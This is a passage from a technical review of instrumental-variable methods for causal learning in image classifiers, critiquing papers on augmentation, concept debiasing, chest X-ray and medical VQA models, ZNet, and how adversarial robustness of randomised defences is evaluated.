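Gaussian noise is the augmentation in this experiment that most resembles the random noise of earlier sections, but it does not meet the theorem's condition that the noise leave f unchanged. Janzing and Schölkopf report that each pixel has a positive influence on the measured intensity, so brightening a pixel would have raised the sensor's reading, but the recorded reading stays the same when noise is added. Noise that acts independently in all nine directions could leave f unchanged only if the picture had no effect.

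The researchers added noise with a tenth of the pixels' covariance matrix, so pixels that vary together receive similar noise. The covariance matrix of the noisy pixels is then 1.1 times the original, and linear regression multiplies every weight by 1/1.1, or 10/11. Correct and false weights both shrink by about 9%, so the noise does not help separate the picture's own effect from the lamps'. For squared terms the factor is (10/11)², or about 0.83, if the pixel values are normally distributed.

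Uniform shrinkage can still improve the score, because ordinary regression did much worse on average than an estimate of zero, and shrinkage moves its weights towards zero. This would also explain why the combined loss has its clearest advantage with Gaussian noise, since that loss acts like stronger noise and shrinks the weights further. The table's rule for α sets the amount of shrinkage directly, by matching the overall size of the weights to an estimate of their true size.

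Shrinkage is a remedy for confounding in some settings. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) considers linear models that produce the same observed data but differ in how much of the correlation is due to confounding, and proves that the best amount of shrinkage increases with the strength of the confounding. But shrinkage needs no instrument or intervention. Comparing the noise with plain shrinkage of the same size would show whether the noise contributes anything beyond shrinkage. Two existing shrinkage methods in the experiment scored 0.821 and 0.823, hardly better than ordinary regression, but their strength was set automatically and was evidently too low.

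In a footnote, the researchers concede that invariance may not hold exactly in practice and leave the matter to later work. In 2026, Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues changed the noise for the same device. They drew random noise for the nine pixels and subtracted its average, so that the total brightness stayed constant. If the pixels contribute equally, this noise satisfies the condition in a linear model. To test what happens when an augmentation violates the condition, they used ordinary Gaussian noise.

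### Coloured digits

The remaining experiment in the 2025 paper uses coloured MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues designed so that colour is a misleading cue. The task is to classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that recognises every digit matches the label only 75% of the time. The digits are green or blue. In training, the colour agrees with the label in 90% of pictures from one source and 80% from another, but it agrees in only 10% of the test pictures. A network that relies on colour does well in training but poorly on the test pictures.

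The program that generates the data picks the colour after the label, so there is no common cause like the one in the standard instrumental-variable graph. Akbar and co-authors therefore use a graph with a loop, in which the picture determines the label, the label determines the colour, and the colour is part of the picture. Setting the picture from outside breaks the loop, and the probability of the label "high digit" is then 0.75 for high digits and 0.25 for low ones, whatever their colour.

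The researchers augmented the data by slightly shifting the pictures and varying their hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. Ordinary training did poorly on the test pictures, and augmentation did substantially better. The combined loss, with α chosen by cross-validation, did best overall, though other methods came close. A 7 is still a 7 when it is slightly bluer, so these changes plausibly don't alter the label function, unlike Gaussian noise on the light-sensor images.

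It is less clear why these changes to the images help. The researchers point out that the changes don't directly manipulate the colour distinction that matters, which is green versus blue. In a linear model, any variation in hue makes colour a noisier cue and lowers its weight, as in the grass example. A neural network, however, can learn a threshold between green and blue, and small changes in hue rarely push a picture across it. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so the gain is an empirical finding about one artificial dataset. Randomly swapping the two colours would target the spurious feature directly, but it would require knowing what that feature is.

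### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Since the noise can't determine f, Akbar and colleagues now use it to narrow a range of possible answers. Their method assumes a limit on the strength of the confounding and finds every effect compatible with both the data and that limit. Augmentation shrinks the range because it adds variation that cannot be due to the confounder. Using the augmentation's random numbers as an instrument shrinks it further by excluding functions that respond to the alteration.

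They tested this on another version of the coloured digits, this time with a true confounder, a hidden coin toss that influences both the colour (red or blue) and the label. The true probability of the label "high digit" is 0.8 for high digits and 0.2 for low ones. Depending on the colour, the best possible prediction from the picture is 0.7 or 0.9 for high digits and 0.1 or 0.3 for low ones, so confounding shifts the prediction by 0.1 from the true probability.

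| Method | Share of ranges containing the true value | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| limit on confounding only | 99.3% | 0.692 |
| with augmentation | 98.9% | 0.560 |
| with augmentation as an instrument | 98.0% | 0.491 |

Augmentation clearly narrows the ranges, and using it as an instrument brings the total reduction to 29%. But probabilities run from 0 to 1, so even the narrowest ranges cover about half of what is possible, and they are far wider than the 0.1 shift that confounding causes. The researchers also set the limit on confounding by choosing the smallest one at which the unaugmented ranges contained the true effect for 99.5% of a set of images. With real photographs, the true effects are unknown, so someone would have to guess the limit.

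## Instruments taken from labels, records or learned features

Several groups have used labels, patient records or other features of the picture as instruments because these can carry information about the label, unlike random noise added after labelling. Nobody randomised these instruments, so independence and exclusion no longer hold by construction.

### The class label as the instrument

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the picture, such as "has a cone-shaped bill", and then predicts the label from those concepts. The predicted concepts serve as the explanation. Training requires pictures that people have annotated with the concepts, and these annotations contain mistakes. If green light reflects off the water onto a black bird, an annotator may mark its back as green, and because the reflection is also in the picture, a network trained on it learns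 to repeat the mistake. Sani and colleagues used such annotations uncorrected when they learned a causal graph over named features. Bahadori and Heckerman (2021), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to clean such annotations with a two-stage regression.

Their graph contains the label Y, the true concepts D, the annotations A, the picture X and a hidden confounder C:

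D = f₁(Y) + noise

A = D + h(C)

X = f₂(C, D) + f₃(Y) + noise

The label is the instrument, the concepts are the treatment and the picture is the outcome. The arrows run from the label to the picture, which is reasonable for birds because the species largely determines what the camera records. The confounder affects both the picture and the annotations, and is assumed to be independent of the label.

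Combining the first two equations and averaging over all pictures with the same label gives

E[A | Y] = f₁(Y) + a constant,

because the average of h(C) is the same for every label. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Estimate the average annotation for each label.
2. Train a network to predict these averages, instead of the original annotations, from the picture.
3. Train another network to predict the label from the predicted concepts.

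After step 1, two-stage least squares would regress the outcome (the picture) on the predicted treatment. Bahadori and Heckerman instead fit the functions in the opposite direction, arguing that the statistical strength of a connection doesn't depend on its direction. That is true of a correlation, but not of a regression slope or a causal effect. Their procedure also ends by predicting the instrument itself, so it is better described as averaging out errors than as instrumental-variable estimation.

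### Does the label meet the conditions?

The label is relevant, since species differ in their bills and colours. Exclusion fails in the model's own equations, because the term f₃(Y) lets the label affect the picture directly. The model includes this term because no list of concepts describes everything about a bird. If D = Y + noise and X = D + 2Y, for example, the instrumental-variable ratio is 3, although the effect of D on X is 1. Bahadori and Heckerman fit the path through the concepts first and leave the rest for a separate network. This determines how much of the label's effect is attributed to each path, but it doesn't restore exclusion. The failure does little harm here only because they never compute the ratio.

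Independence matters more, because the method removes only contamination that is unrelated to the label. Suppose that neither of two species has a green back, but reflections from water mislead annotators into recording one in 60% of the photos of the first species and 5% of the photos of the second. The averages are then 0.6 and 0.05, and the method treats the difference as real. Similarly, a classifier learns the grass around a cow because it is related to the label, so the method does not remove it.

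Averaging also removes true differences within a species. Male cardinals are red and females are mostly brown. If half the photos show males, the target for "red breast" is about 0.5 for every cardinal, so the "debiased" explanation is wrong for both sexes. In the equations, such differences are part of the noise in D, which the method is designed to remove.

The method was motivated by results from a dataset of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. A network predicted 112 of the 312 annotated concepts more accurately from the photo than was possible from the species average. Bahadori and Heckerman attribute this to noise or confounding, and note that the ten concepts with the largest gaps all concern colour. The gaps could also arise because a photo can show the individual bird's sex, age and plumage, which are lost in the species average.

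### Simulated concepts and real birds

In the simulation, each case has 100 label values, 100 concepts, 100 hidden confounders and a "picture" of 100 numbers, connected by random matrices. The label doesn't affect the picture directly, so exclusion holds, unlike in the graph. With up to a million cases, the concepts estimated with debiasing correlated more closely with the true ones than those estimated without it, and more data didn't remove the bias of the ordinary method. But all the correlations were below about 0.3, because 100 numbers are not enough to separate 100 concepts from 100 confounders. In a second version, where the label and the confounders acted in separate directions, correlations were above 0.6, and the debiased method recovered the concepts almost perfectly as the data grew.

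On the bird photos, debiasing raised the average rank correlation between the predicted concepts and the species averages from 0.406 to 0.508. This is hardly surprising, since the debiased network learns to predict the species averages. More impressively, the share of test photos whose correct species was among the model's top five guesses rose from 39.5% to 49.3%.

But the species averages identify the species, since each has its own list of 312 numbers. Step 2 therefore in effect trains the network to recognise species, and step 3 decodes the list into a species name. A useful control would be to give each species a random list of numbers instead. If accuracy rose as much, cleaner concepts would not explain the gain.

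The remove-and-retrain test checks whether the method ranks concepts correctly. For each photo, Bahadori and Heckerman scored each concept by how far its predicted value exceeded its average over all photos. They set the lowest-scoring concepts to zero, in shares from 10% to 95%, then retrained the network that predicts the species and measured its accuracy again. They repeated the experiment three times. At every share, the debiased model kept more of its initial accuracy than the other model did. Removing a small share improved both models, and both still did reasonably well with only 5% of the concepts left.

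The test has two weaknesses. The scores differ between photos, so the retrained network may be able to predict the species from the pattern of zeros alone. The score also doesn't involve the network that predicts the species, so a concept can score high without affecting the prediction, and the absence of a feature always scores low even if the network relies on it.

Individual photos show both the benefit and the risk of the method. Ivory gulls are white, but for some of them annotators couldn't see the back and gave "green back" a value of 0.5. The debiased model predicted 0.08, which is clearly better. In a photo of a pelagic cormorant, the annotator marked the back as definitely green. The model predicted 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12, and Bahadori and Heckerman attribute the annotation to the light and reflections. But adult pelagic cormorants have a greenish gloss in good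 light, so the annotator may have been right.

### Chest X-rays and patient data

A hospital's X-rays may contain letter markers or medical devices that accompany certain diseases. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Instrumental Variable Learning for Chest X-ray Classification*, treat these as confounders and want the classifier to rely on the diseased tissue instead. They have no existing instrument, so they train a network to produce one.

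The network extracts features from the X-ray and splits them into an "instrument" and a "confounder". One part of the training objective trains the instrument to predict the disease, and another pushes predictions from the confounder towards equal probabilities for all classes. A further module combines the instrument with patient data, such as age, sex and the angle from which the X-ray was taken. The network then computes a "causal representation" from the instrument and the confounder, and passes it to the final classifier along with the confounder.

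The split seems to put real confounders in the instrument. A letter marker, for example, is a problem because it helps predict the disease in the training data. Features trained to be useless for prediction therefore can't represent it, and training rewards the instrument for including it.

The final step doesn't remove confounding either. Two-stage least squares keeps only the part of the treatment that the instrument predicts, but here the confounder enters both the causal representation and the classifier. Patient data are also doubtful instruments. Age affects the risk of many diseases directly, so exclusion fails if the outcome is the true diagnosis. The angle of the X-ray often depends on whether the patient can stand, so it may be a sign of severe illness, and therefore of the confounding the method is meant to remove.

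Nie and colleagues add three losses intended to make the instrument valid. The first reduces the mutual information between the instrument and the confounder, the second increases it between the instrument and the causal representation, and the third reduces it between the instrument and the diagnosis. The third loss misstates the exclusion condition. A valid instrument should be unrelated to the outcome once the treatment and the confounder are held constant, but otherwise it should be related to the outcome whenever the treatment has an effect. In the linear model, Cov(R, Y) = aβ · Var(R), so if the instrument remains relevant, forcing this covariance to zero forces the effect β to zero. The third loss also conflicts with the one that trains the instrument to predict the disease.

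The results are AUC values. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random picture with the disease higher than a random picture without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | Pictures | Conditions | Best earlier method compared | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 14 | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | 5 | 0.917 | 0.923 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | 13 | 0.807 | 0.812 |

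Nie and colleagues' method made its largest gain on ChestX-ray14 for pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lungs), scoring 0.89 compared with 0.81 for the next best method. Its lead on MIMIC-CXR comes from an unequal comparison, because the earlier method has no result for "support devices", on which theirs scores 0.891. Over the twelve conditions that both report, the earlier method averages 0.807 and theirs 0.806.

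They also tested parts of the method separately on MIMIC-CXR:

| Modules included | Without the three validity losses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.717 | 0.725 |
| fusion with patient data | 0.746 | 0.769 |
| instrument learning | 0.751 | 0.773 |
| both | 0.812 | 0.812 |

The validity losses slightly improve the incomplete versions but not the full model. These losses are the main reason for calling the learned features an instrument, so the good results evidently don't depend on having a valid one. Testing on X-rays from a hospital not used in training would be a better check for confounding than measuring accuracy on the same collection. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a valid instrument can be learned entirely from X-rays and records is a limitation.

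### Questions about medical images

Three years later, *Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), with Weizhi Nie as corresponding author, applied the idea to programs that answer questions about medical images, such as where in the lung a problem is. The paper divides confounders into observable and hidden ones. For the observable ones, such as common combinations of findings and phrasings, it approximates backdoor adjustment, which averages the prediction over all values of the confounder, weighted by how common each value is overall. For the hidden ones, it learns an instrument.

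One shared network processes the picture and the question, and two smaller networks turn the result into an instrument and a confounder. The paper acknowledges that taking both from the same source puts their independence at risk, and it uses a loss to separate them. But the loss separates the instrument only from the confounder that the network computes, so a hidden confounder, such as an undocumented trait of the patient, could still influence the instrument.

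In one respect, this design is closer to two-stage regression than the 2023 design. It computes the final representation from the instrument alone, so the learned confounder no longer enters the answer directly. But this makes the mistaken version of exclusion more of a problem, because the program must answer using only the instrument while one of its losses penalises the instrument for containing information about the answer. That loss has a small weight, which probably explains why training still works.

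The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three datasets:

| Version | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| best earlier method compared | 79.4 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| neither component | 78.3 | 83.0 | 59.9 |
| backdoor adjustment only | 80.9 | 85.8 | 63.9 |
| instrument only | 81.4 | 85.2 | 61.1 |
| both | 82.5 | 88.6 | 66.4 |
| both, without the relevance loss | 80.9 | 85.2 | 64.3 |
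| both, without the independence loss | 82.0 | 86.2 | 64.8 |
| both, without the exclusion loss | 81.8 | 88.1 | 65.1 |

This time every loss contributes, though sometimes very little. VQA-RAD has 3,515 questions, so half a percentage point is fewer than 18 questions even if all of them were used for testing. The relevance loss matters most, and without it the instrument adds almost nothing to backdoor adjustment. This loss keeps the instrument informative about the picture and the question, which would help any program that answers from a compressed summary, whether or not the summary is a valid instrument.

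Xu and colleagues also used SLAKE-CP, a version of SLAKE in which the common answers differ between training and test. Their program got 52.9% right, compared with 49.2% for the next best. This is better evidence that the program avoids shortcuts than any result on the ordinary datasets. But they didn't test the two components separately on SLAKE-CP, so the improvement may be due to backdoor adjustment.

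### Colour as an instrument for shape

Similar proposals exist for classifiers that must handle pictures from new sources. *Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders* (2021) uses the features of pictures from one source as the instrument for those from another. It learns the distribution of one set of features given the other, then predicts labels from that distribution. Cao, Qiao and colleagues argue in *Automatic Visual Instrumental Variable Learning for Confounding-Resistant Domain Generalization* (2025) that instruments chosen in advance often violate the conditions. They learn instruments from the pictures instead, and suggest that colour and texture are often approximately valid instruments for shape and contour.

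Colour seems unlikely to qualify as an instrument for shape. Repainting an animal doesn't change its shape. If the two are correlated across pictures, the species or the setting probably influences both, which would violate the independence or exclusion assumption. A classifier may also respond to colour directly, a possibility that Goyal and colleagues designed their red and green bars to test.

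### Retraining a model before explaining it

Researchers can use an instrument already in the data to train a model, and standard explanation methods applied to that model then give better answers about the world. *Data-Faithful Feature Attribution* (Sun, Xia and Liu, 2024) distinguishes explanations that are faithful to the model, which concern a feature's effect on the output, from those that are faithful to the data, which concern its effect on the label.

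In their example, income depends on education, working time and ability, but ability is missing from the data:

income = education · time + ability,

where education is ability plus a random amount. Ability, the random amount and time each lie between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Consider someone with an education of 1.5 and a working time of 1. SHAP credits education with the average change in expected income when its value becomes known, over both orders in which the two features can be revealed. If education comes first, the product rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If it comes second, the product rises from 1 to 1.5. The correct credit is therefore (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375.

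A model trained in the usual way adds another 0.25 to education's contribution, for a total of 0.625, because an education of 1.5 raises the expected ability from 0.5 to 0.75. The paper reports the two results as 0.625 and 0.875 because it uses 0.5 instead of 1 for one of the averages; the difference is 0.25 either way. SHAP describes the model correctly, but education's contribution in that model includes an effect of ability.

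The remedy is to train a new DeepIV-style model, with an instrument for education, and then explain it with SHAP or integrated gradients. The paper reports up to 67% less error than existing methods on real data, with error measured by the ratio of the credits.

Its proposed instrument for education is parents' education. This surely affects how long people stay in school, but it may also affect their income through family money and contacts, or be related to inherited ability. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that violations make the method less effective, depending on their severity. For linear systems, *Bounding causal effects with leaky instruments* offers a more cautious approach that allows some violation of exclusion and returns a range of possible effects.

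Sun and colleagues developed their method for named features rather than images, with examples involving income, loan decisions and illness. Applying it to photographs would require an instrument that changed the scene before anyone labelled it. The method also explains a newly trained model, so it can't show whether an existing classifier relies on grass, and its designers say this isn't their aim.

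### Instruments learned from covariates

If a dataset contains several candidate instruments, statistical tests can sometimes identify the valid ones. *Data-Driven Selection of Instrumental Variables for Additive Nonlinear, Constant Effects Models* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives such a test, but it requires the treatment to have the same effect on everyone. *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations* (Dean, Fields and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZNet, which constructs an instrument from the covariates (the other variables recorded for each person) and so needs no candidates.

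ZNet divides the information in the covariates between two networks, one producing the instrument and the other the observed confounders. Training rewards the instrument for predicting the treatment, and the confounders for predicting the outcome when combined with the treatment. It penalises any relation between the instrument and either the confounders or the residual, which is the part of the outcome that another network can't predict from the treatment and all the covariates. DeepIV, DFIV or two-stage least squares can then use the learned instrument.

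The residual is a poor test of whether a learned instrument is valid. If a network predicts the outcome as well as the treatment and covariates allow, its errors are uncorrelated with every function of the covariates, including every possible learned instrument, valid or not. The instrument can still be related to the hidden confounder, because the prediction already accounts for any information the covariates contain about the confounder. Learned instruments also have the problem that Stewart found with products of observed variables, since a nonlinear effect of the covariates on the outcome can look like an effect of the treatment.

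Dean and colleagues tested ZNet on 180 datasets that combined real covariates, from a study of home visits to premature infants, with a simulated treatment and outcome. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the true effect. TARNet is a network that does not adjust for hidden confounding.

| Method | All 180 datasets | 40 datasets with hidden confounding and no instrument |
|---|---|---|
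| TARNet | 0.442 | 0.619 |
| ZNet with DeepIV | 0.412 | 0.566 |
| ZNet with DFIV | 0.544 | 0.773 |

With DeepIV, ZNet does slightly better than ignoring the problem, but the differences are no larger than the standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.1. With DFIV, it does worse. Real instruments do little better on the 120 datasets that have one, with an error of 0.406 using DeepIV, so the learned instruments aren't the only cause of the poor results.

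Another test used 35,463 electrocardiograms, with age and sex as the hidden confounders. The treatment and outcome were again simulated. ZNet's estimate was off by 13%, compared with 67% for ordinary regression. But the instrument's correlations with the two hidden confounders were 0.24 and −0.15, while its correlation with the residual was 0.015. An analyst with real data could compute only the correlation with the residual, and so would miss the instrument's correlation with the confounders.

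Dean and colleagues expect images and other complex data to contain more hidden instruments than ordinary tables do. One of their examples is a trace of the hospital in a medical image, since hospitals may prefer different treatments for reasons unrelated to the patient. Nie and colleagues treated similar traces, such as letter markers, as confounders. They would be right if some hospitals also receive sicker patients, but the images alone don't show whether that is the case.

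Dean and colleagues repeatedly warn against trusting the instruments ZNet learns. They point out that their training conditions are not equivalent to the conditions for a valid instrument and that they have no proof ZNet produces one, which they say "greatly limits the applicability of the approach".

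## How the cases compare and what robustness scores can show

Eight of the studies that used or constructed an instrument compare as follows:

| Method | Instrument | Treatment | Outcome | Supposed confounder | Linear model? | Check of validity | True effect known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiiV | random masks | picture | prediction | fragile local patterns | yes | argument only | no |
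| CausalIB | noise in a feature layer | image data | prediction | style | yes | argument only | no |
| CAFE | adversarial changes in a feature layer | attacked activations | "causal features" | whatever makes networks vulnerable | no | correlations and accuracies | no |
| Augmentation with fixed labels | random numbers that control the alteration | altered picture | recorded label | any common cause of picture and label | in the theory | by design, if the alteration leaves the label function unchanged | yes, in the simulation and on the optical device |
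| Concept debiasing | class label | concepts | picture | reflections and similar sources of error | no | argument only | only the true concepts, in a simulation |
| Chest X-ray classifier | learned features and patient data | learned representation | diagnosis | markers and devices | no | three training losses | no |
| DFIV | size, rotation and horizontal position of a heart | picture of the heart | number computed from it | vertical position | no | by design | yes |
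| ZNet | feature learned from patient data | simulated treatment | simulated outcome | hidden patient data | no | correlation with prediction errors | yes |

In three of these studies, the researchers could compare estimated effects with true ones, and the results were mixed. On the optical device, no method did better on average than assuming that the picture has no effect. ZNet combined with DFIV did worse than ignoring the confounder. The papers on CiiV, CausalIB and CAFE report robust accuracy instead, and all three methods raised it, but a badly wrong effect estimate would not show up in that score.

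### From robust accuracy to causal features

High robust accuracy doesn't establish that a network relies on the features that make a label true. The argument for using it shows at most that a network relying only on those features should resist attack, because an imperceptible change can't alter them.

Suppose a classifier answers "cow" whenever the average green value (from 0 to 1) in the lower half of the picture exceeds 0.5. An attack limited to 8/255 per pixel value can shift that average by at most about 0.031. If the average is above 0.6 in every picture of a pasture and below 0.4 in every other picture, no such attack can change the classifier's answer. If all cows in the dataset stand in pastures and nothing else does, the classifier has a robust accuracy of 100%, even though it only detects pasture.

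The original argument is also doubtful, because a network may recognise a bird by its bill but use a bill detector so sensitive that faint noise disrupts it.

The two-feature example of Korshunova and colleagues shows that robustness has little to do with causation. Their program draws the label first and then generates both features from it, so neither feature causes the label. Yet one feature is hard to attack and the other is easy, because the first has a much wider range.

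### Smoother networks and hidden gradients

Training that makes a network's scores less sensitive to small changes in the picture raises robust accuracy, whether the network relies on the cow or the grass. Plain training with random noise does this, and it accounts for most of CiiV's robustness on CIFAR-10.

A defence can also raise the score by making gradients less useful to the attack. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a step to adversarially trained networks that replaces any activation close to its average over the training data with that average. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, then a record. But the gradient through a replaced activation is zero, which is also why Amini and colleagues add the step only after training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists a further attack that substitutes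 a smooth function for this step when computing gradients. Under that attack, accuracy is 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%.

In a more extreme case, Korshunova and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 without any defence. Under PGD with 20 steps and a single random start, some of them had higher accuracy than the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained network. Under a combination of stronger attacks with 5 to 10 restarts and 100 to 200 steps, the undefended networks had zero accuracy.

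Korshunova and colleagues' best bottleneck network kept 15.8% accuracy under these attacks, but its error was almost flat in places around a test image, so an attacker could learn little from its gradients. They concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the robustness of bottleneck models, and that their own experiments did not settle whether a bottleneck makes a network more robust than having no defense, partly because results varied so much between training runs.

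### Averaging over a defence's randomness

Defences that use randomness need a special test, because a change that fools the network on one random draw may fail on the next. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore attacks the average over draws, a method called expectation over transformation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker computes gradients for several draws and follows their mean.

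The number of draws needed depends on how much the gradients differ. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives the mean squared error of the estimated gradient as V/K, where V is the variance of the gradients and K is the number of draws. Suppose V is 100 times the squared length of the true average gradient. With one draw, the typical error is ten times as long as that gradient. With 20 draws it is still 2.2 times as long, and reducing it to half the gradient's length takes 400 draws.

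A defence whose gradients vary a lot can therefore look robust because the test used too few draws. *DRIFT* (2025) presents a random defence whose robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255 fell by about 19 points when PGD averaged 20 draws instead of 5. Of these points, 6.34 were lost between 10 and 20 draws, so more draws would probably have lowered the score further.

Switching off the randomness also shows how much a robustness score depends on it. Ye and colleagues add noise to the image and small trainable modules to an already robust network. Before they add a final filter, their network's accuracy is 69.99% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over random draws. Without the noise, its accuracy is 37.38%, compared with 46.99% for the network they started from, so the trained modules don't make the network robust on their own.

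*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), by contrast, reports that deterministic versions of the defences it examines were just as robust. These results may be compatible, because removing the noise gives the modules inputs they were not trained on, whereas a deterministic version can keep one fixed draw of the noise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing one draw and checking that attacks then succeed. If they don't, the attack is probably faulty.

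Scoring also needs fresh random draws, because a random network may classify the same attacked picture correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) re-scored pictures from an earlier attack and found substantially higher robust accuracy than originally reported. A defence can therefore look weaker than it is because of careless scoring, or stronger because of a careless attack.

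Neither Tang and colleagues nor Hua and colleagues report averaging over draws. Both groups describe AutoAttack as a set of four attacks, whereas the randomised version that Ye and colleagues use has two, so both groups probably ran the standard version. A poorly suited attack can make a random defence look more robust than it is. Sitawarin and colleagues re-tested a random defence whose designers had reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and found that a poor approximation of the gradients had inflated its apparent robustness.

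### The sanity checks

Both groups anticipated such doubts and answered them with checks similar to those in the 2019 guide. Tang and colleagues vary the number of steps and the allowed size of the change, and they also compare attacks with different goals. CiiV's accuracy under PGD is 50.75% when the attacker accepts any wrong class and 74.37% when the attacker aims for the least likely class. Accuracy is expected to be lower in the first case when gradients are informative.

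Hua and colleagues also use the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is designed to raise a wrong class's score above the right one's. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, CausalIB has 35.44% accuracy, compared with 18.04% for the plain bottleneck.

Some of the attacks are too weak for these checks to be informative. One gradient-free attack on CiiV estimates gradients from the network's outputs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. CiiV keeps 86.75% accuracy under this attack, but an undefended network keeps 68.60%, even though AutoAttack reduces the undefended network's accuracy to zero with half the limit. On MNIST, an undefended network keeps 88.92% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack that Hua and colleagues use.

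A defence can also pass several good checks and still have an inflated score. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a randomised classifier from units that behave like coupled oscillators. It scored 76.63% under AutoAttack with 20 draws per step. Two checks were reassuring, since more PGD steps lowered its accuracy and an attack without gradients did less damage than AutoAttack. But images designed to fool a different, ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 70.59%. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower the figure further.

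### CiiV in two papers

CiiV's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack is 43.23% in its own paper and 26.33% in the CausalIB paper. The headline figures come from different networks, ResNet-18 and the older AlexNet, but both papers also tested others:

| Source | Network | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 86.89 | 50.75 | 43.23 |
| Tang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.25 | 43.89 | 38.24 |
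| Hua and colleagues | AlexNet | 89.50 | 33.62 | 26.33 |
| Hua and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 91.53 | 42.30 | 33.14 |
| Hua and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 92.05 | 43.66 | 34.20 |

With the same network, WideResNet-34-10, the gap shrinks from 17 points to 4. Under PGD it almost disappears, although Tang and colleagues used 10 steps and Hua and colleagues used 20. Most of the 17-point gap therefore probably comes from the choice of network.

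The remaining 4 points may be due to differences in training. Hua and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data and Tang and colleagues for 110, and they used different optimisers. Hua and colleagues' CiiV network is also 5 points more accurate on unaltered pictures, which suggests a different balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. Tang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they averaged more random brightness offsets.

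The reported scores don't establish whether CausalIB or CiiV is more robust. Under AutoAttack, CausalIB leads CiiV by at most 2.4 points with any of these networks, which is less than the 4-point difference between the two papers' scores for CiiV itself. Under PGD with WideResNet, CiiV is slightly ahead, at 43.66% against 43.05%.

### Current records

The highest fully tested score for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench is 73.71%, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues achieved it with a large network from 2024, trained on adversarial examples with 300 million additional generated images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) instead names MeanSparse as the most robust model because he uses the plain AutoAttack score, which is 75.28%. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still gives about 74% as the state of the art in October 2026. It adds that training took more than 10²¹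 arithmetic operations, and that Bartoldson and colleagues project that reaching a ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰.

The newer random defences have higher reported scores, with 76.63% for the oscillator network and 76.11% for the full version of DIGN. But RobustBench excludes random models, and these scores are hard to compare with the leaderboard because they come from a different test. CausalDiff's score is even higher, but it is an average over several attacks and isn't comparable either.

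None of these leading methods uses an instrument, and neither CiiV nor CausalIB is on the leaderboard. CiiV's 43.23% would put it 82nd of the 98 robust models that Bunzel counts, whose average is 53.44%. CiiV combined with adversarial training reached 54.21%, and the best network trained with CAFE reached 51.3%.

Larger models and more training images explain much of the gap between CiiV and the top RobustBench scores. RobustBench's best ResNet-18 trained without extra images scores 52.48%, so CiiV's 54.21% with adversarial training on the same architecture would be respectable if it held up in a test that averages over the masks and offsets.

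### A test with known effects

A test of the causal claim needs pictures whose features have effects that the researcher chose. A program could draw birds with a bill of length A on a background with an amount of grass G, and compute a numerical label Y:

A = aR + bC + U

G = C + W

Y = βA + gC + V

Here C is the hidden confounder, R is the instrument, and U, V and W are independent noise. The bill's effect on the label is β, and the grass has no effect. The method under test receives the pictures, the labels and R, but not C. Because R changes the bill before the program computes the label, it can provide information about the bill's effect on the label, unlike noise added to a finished photograph.

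The score is the error |β̂ − β|, where β̂ is the method's estimate. The researcher should vary β and include zero, since a method that always finds an effect would otherwise score well. The baselines are ordinary regression and an estimate of zero. In some datasets, R should also affect Y directly, with a coefficient h. The instrumental-variable ratio is then off by h/a, and the researcher can see whether the method's validity checks detect the problem.

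CiiV, CausalIB and CAFE produce a classifier instead of an estimate. To test them, the researcher can make the label a class and have the program redraw each test picture with only one feature changed. The average change in the classifier's output is the feature's effect on the output, and the researcher can compare it with the planted effect on the label. Suppose a longer bill raises the true probability of a class by 0.6 and grass has no effect. A classifier whose output rises by 0.5 for the longer bill and 0.2 for grass then has errors of 0.1 and 0.2. This test requires no attack, so hidden gradients can't distort the result. If the classifier is random, the researcher only needs to average its outputs over many draws.

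The most revealing variation would be to swap which feature is easy to see:

| Feature that causes the label | Feature that only accompanies it | A method that finds causes relies on | A method that only suppresses faint features relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| bold | faint | the cause | the cause |
| faint | bold | the cause | the accompanying feature |

Both methods score well on robust accuracy in the first row. In the second row, the wrong method scores better, because an attacker can erase the faint cause but not the bold accompanying feature. Training each method with and without its causal term would show whether that term accounts for its robust accuracy.

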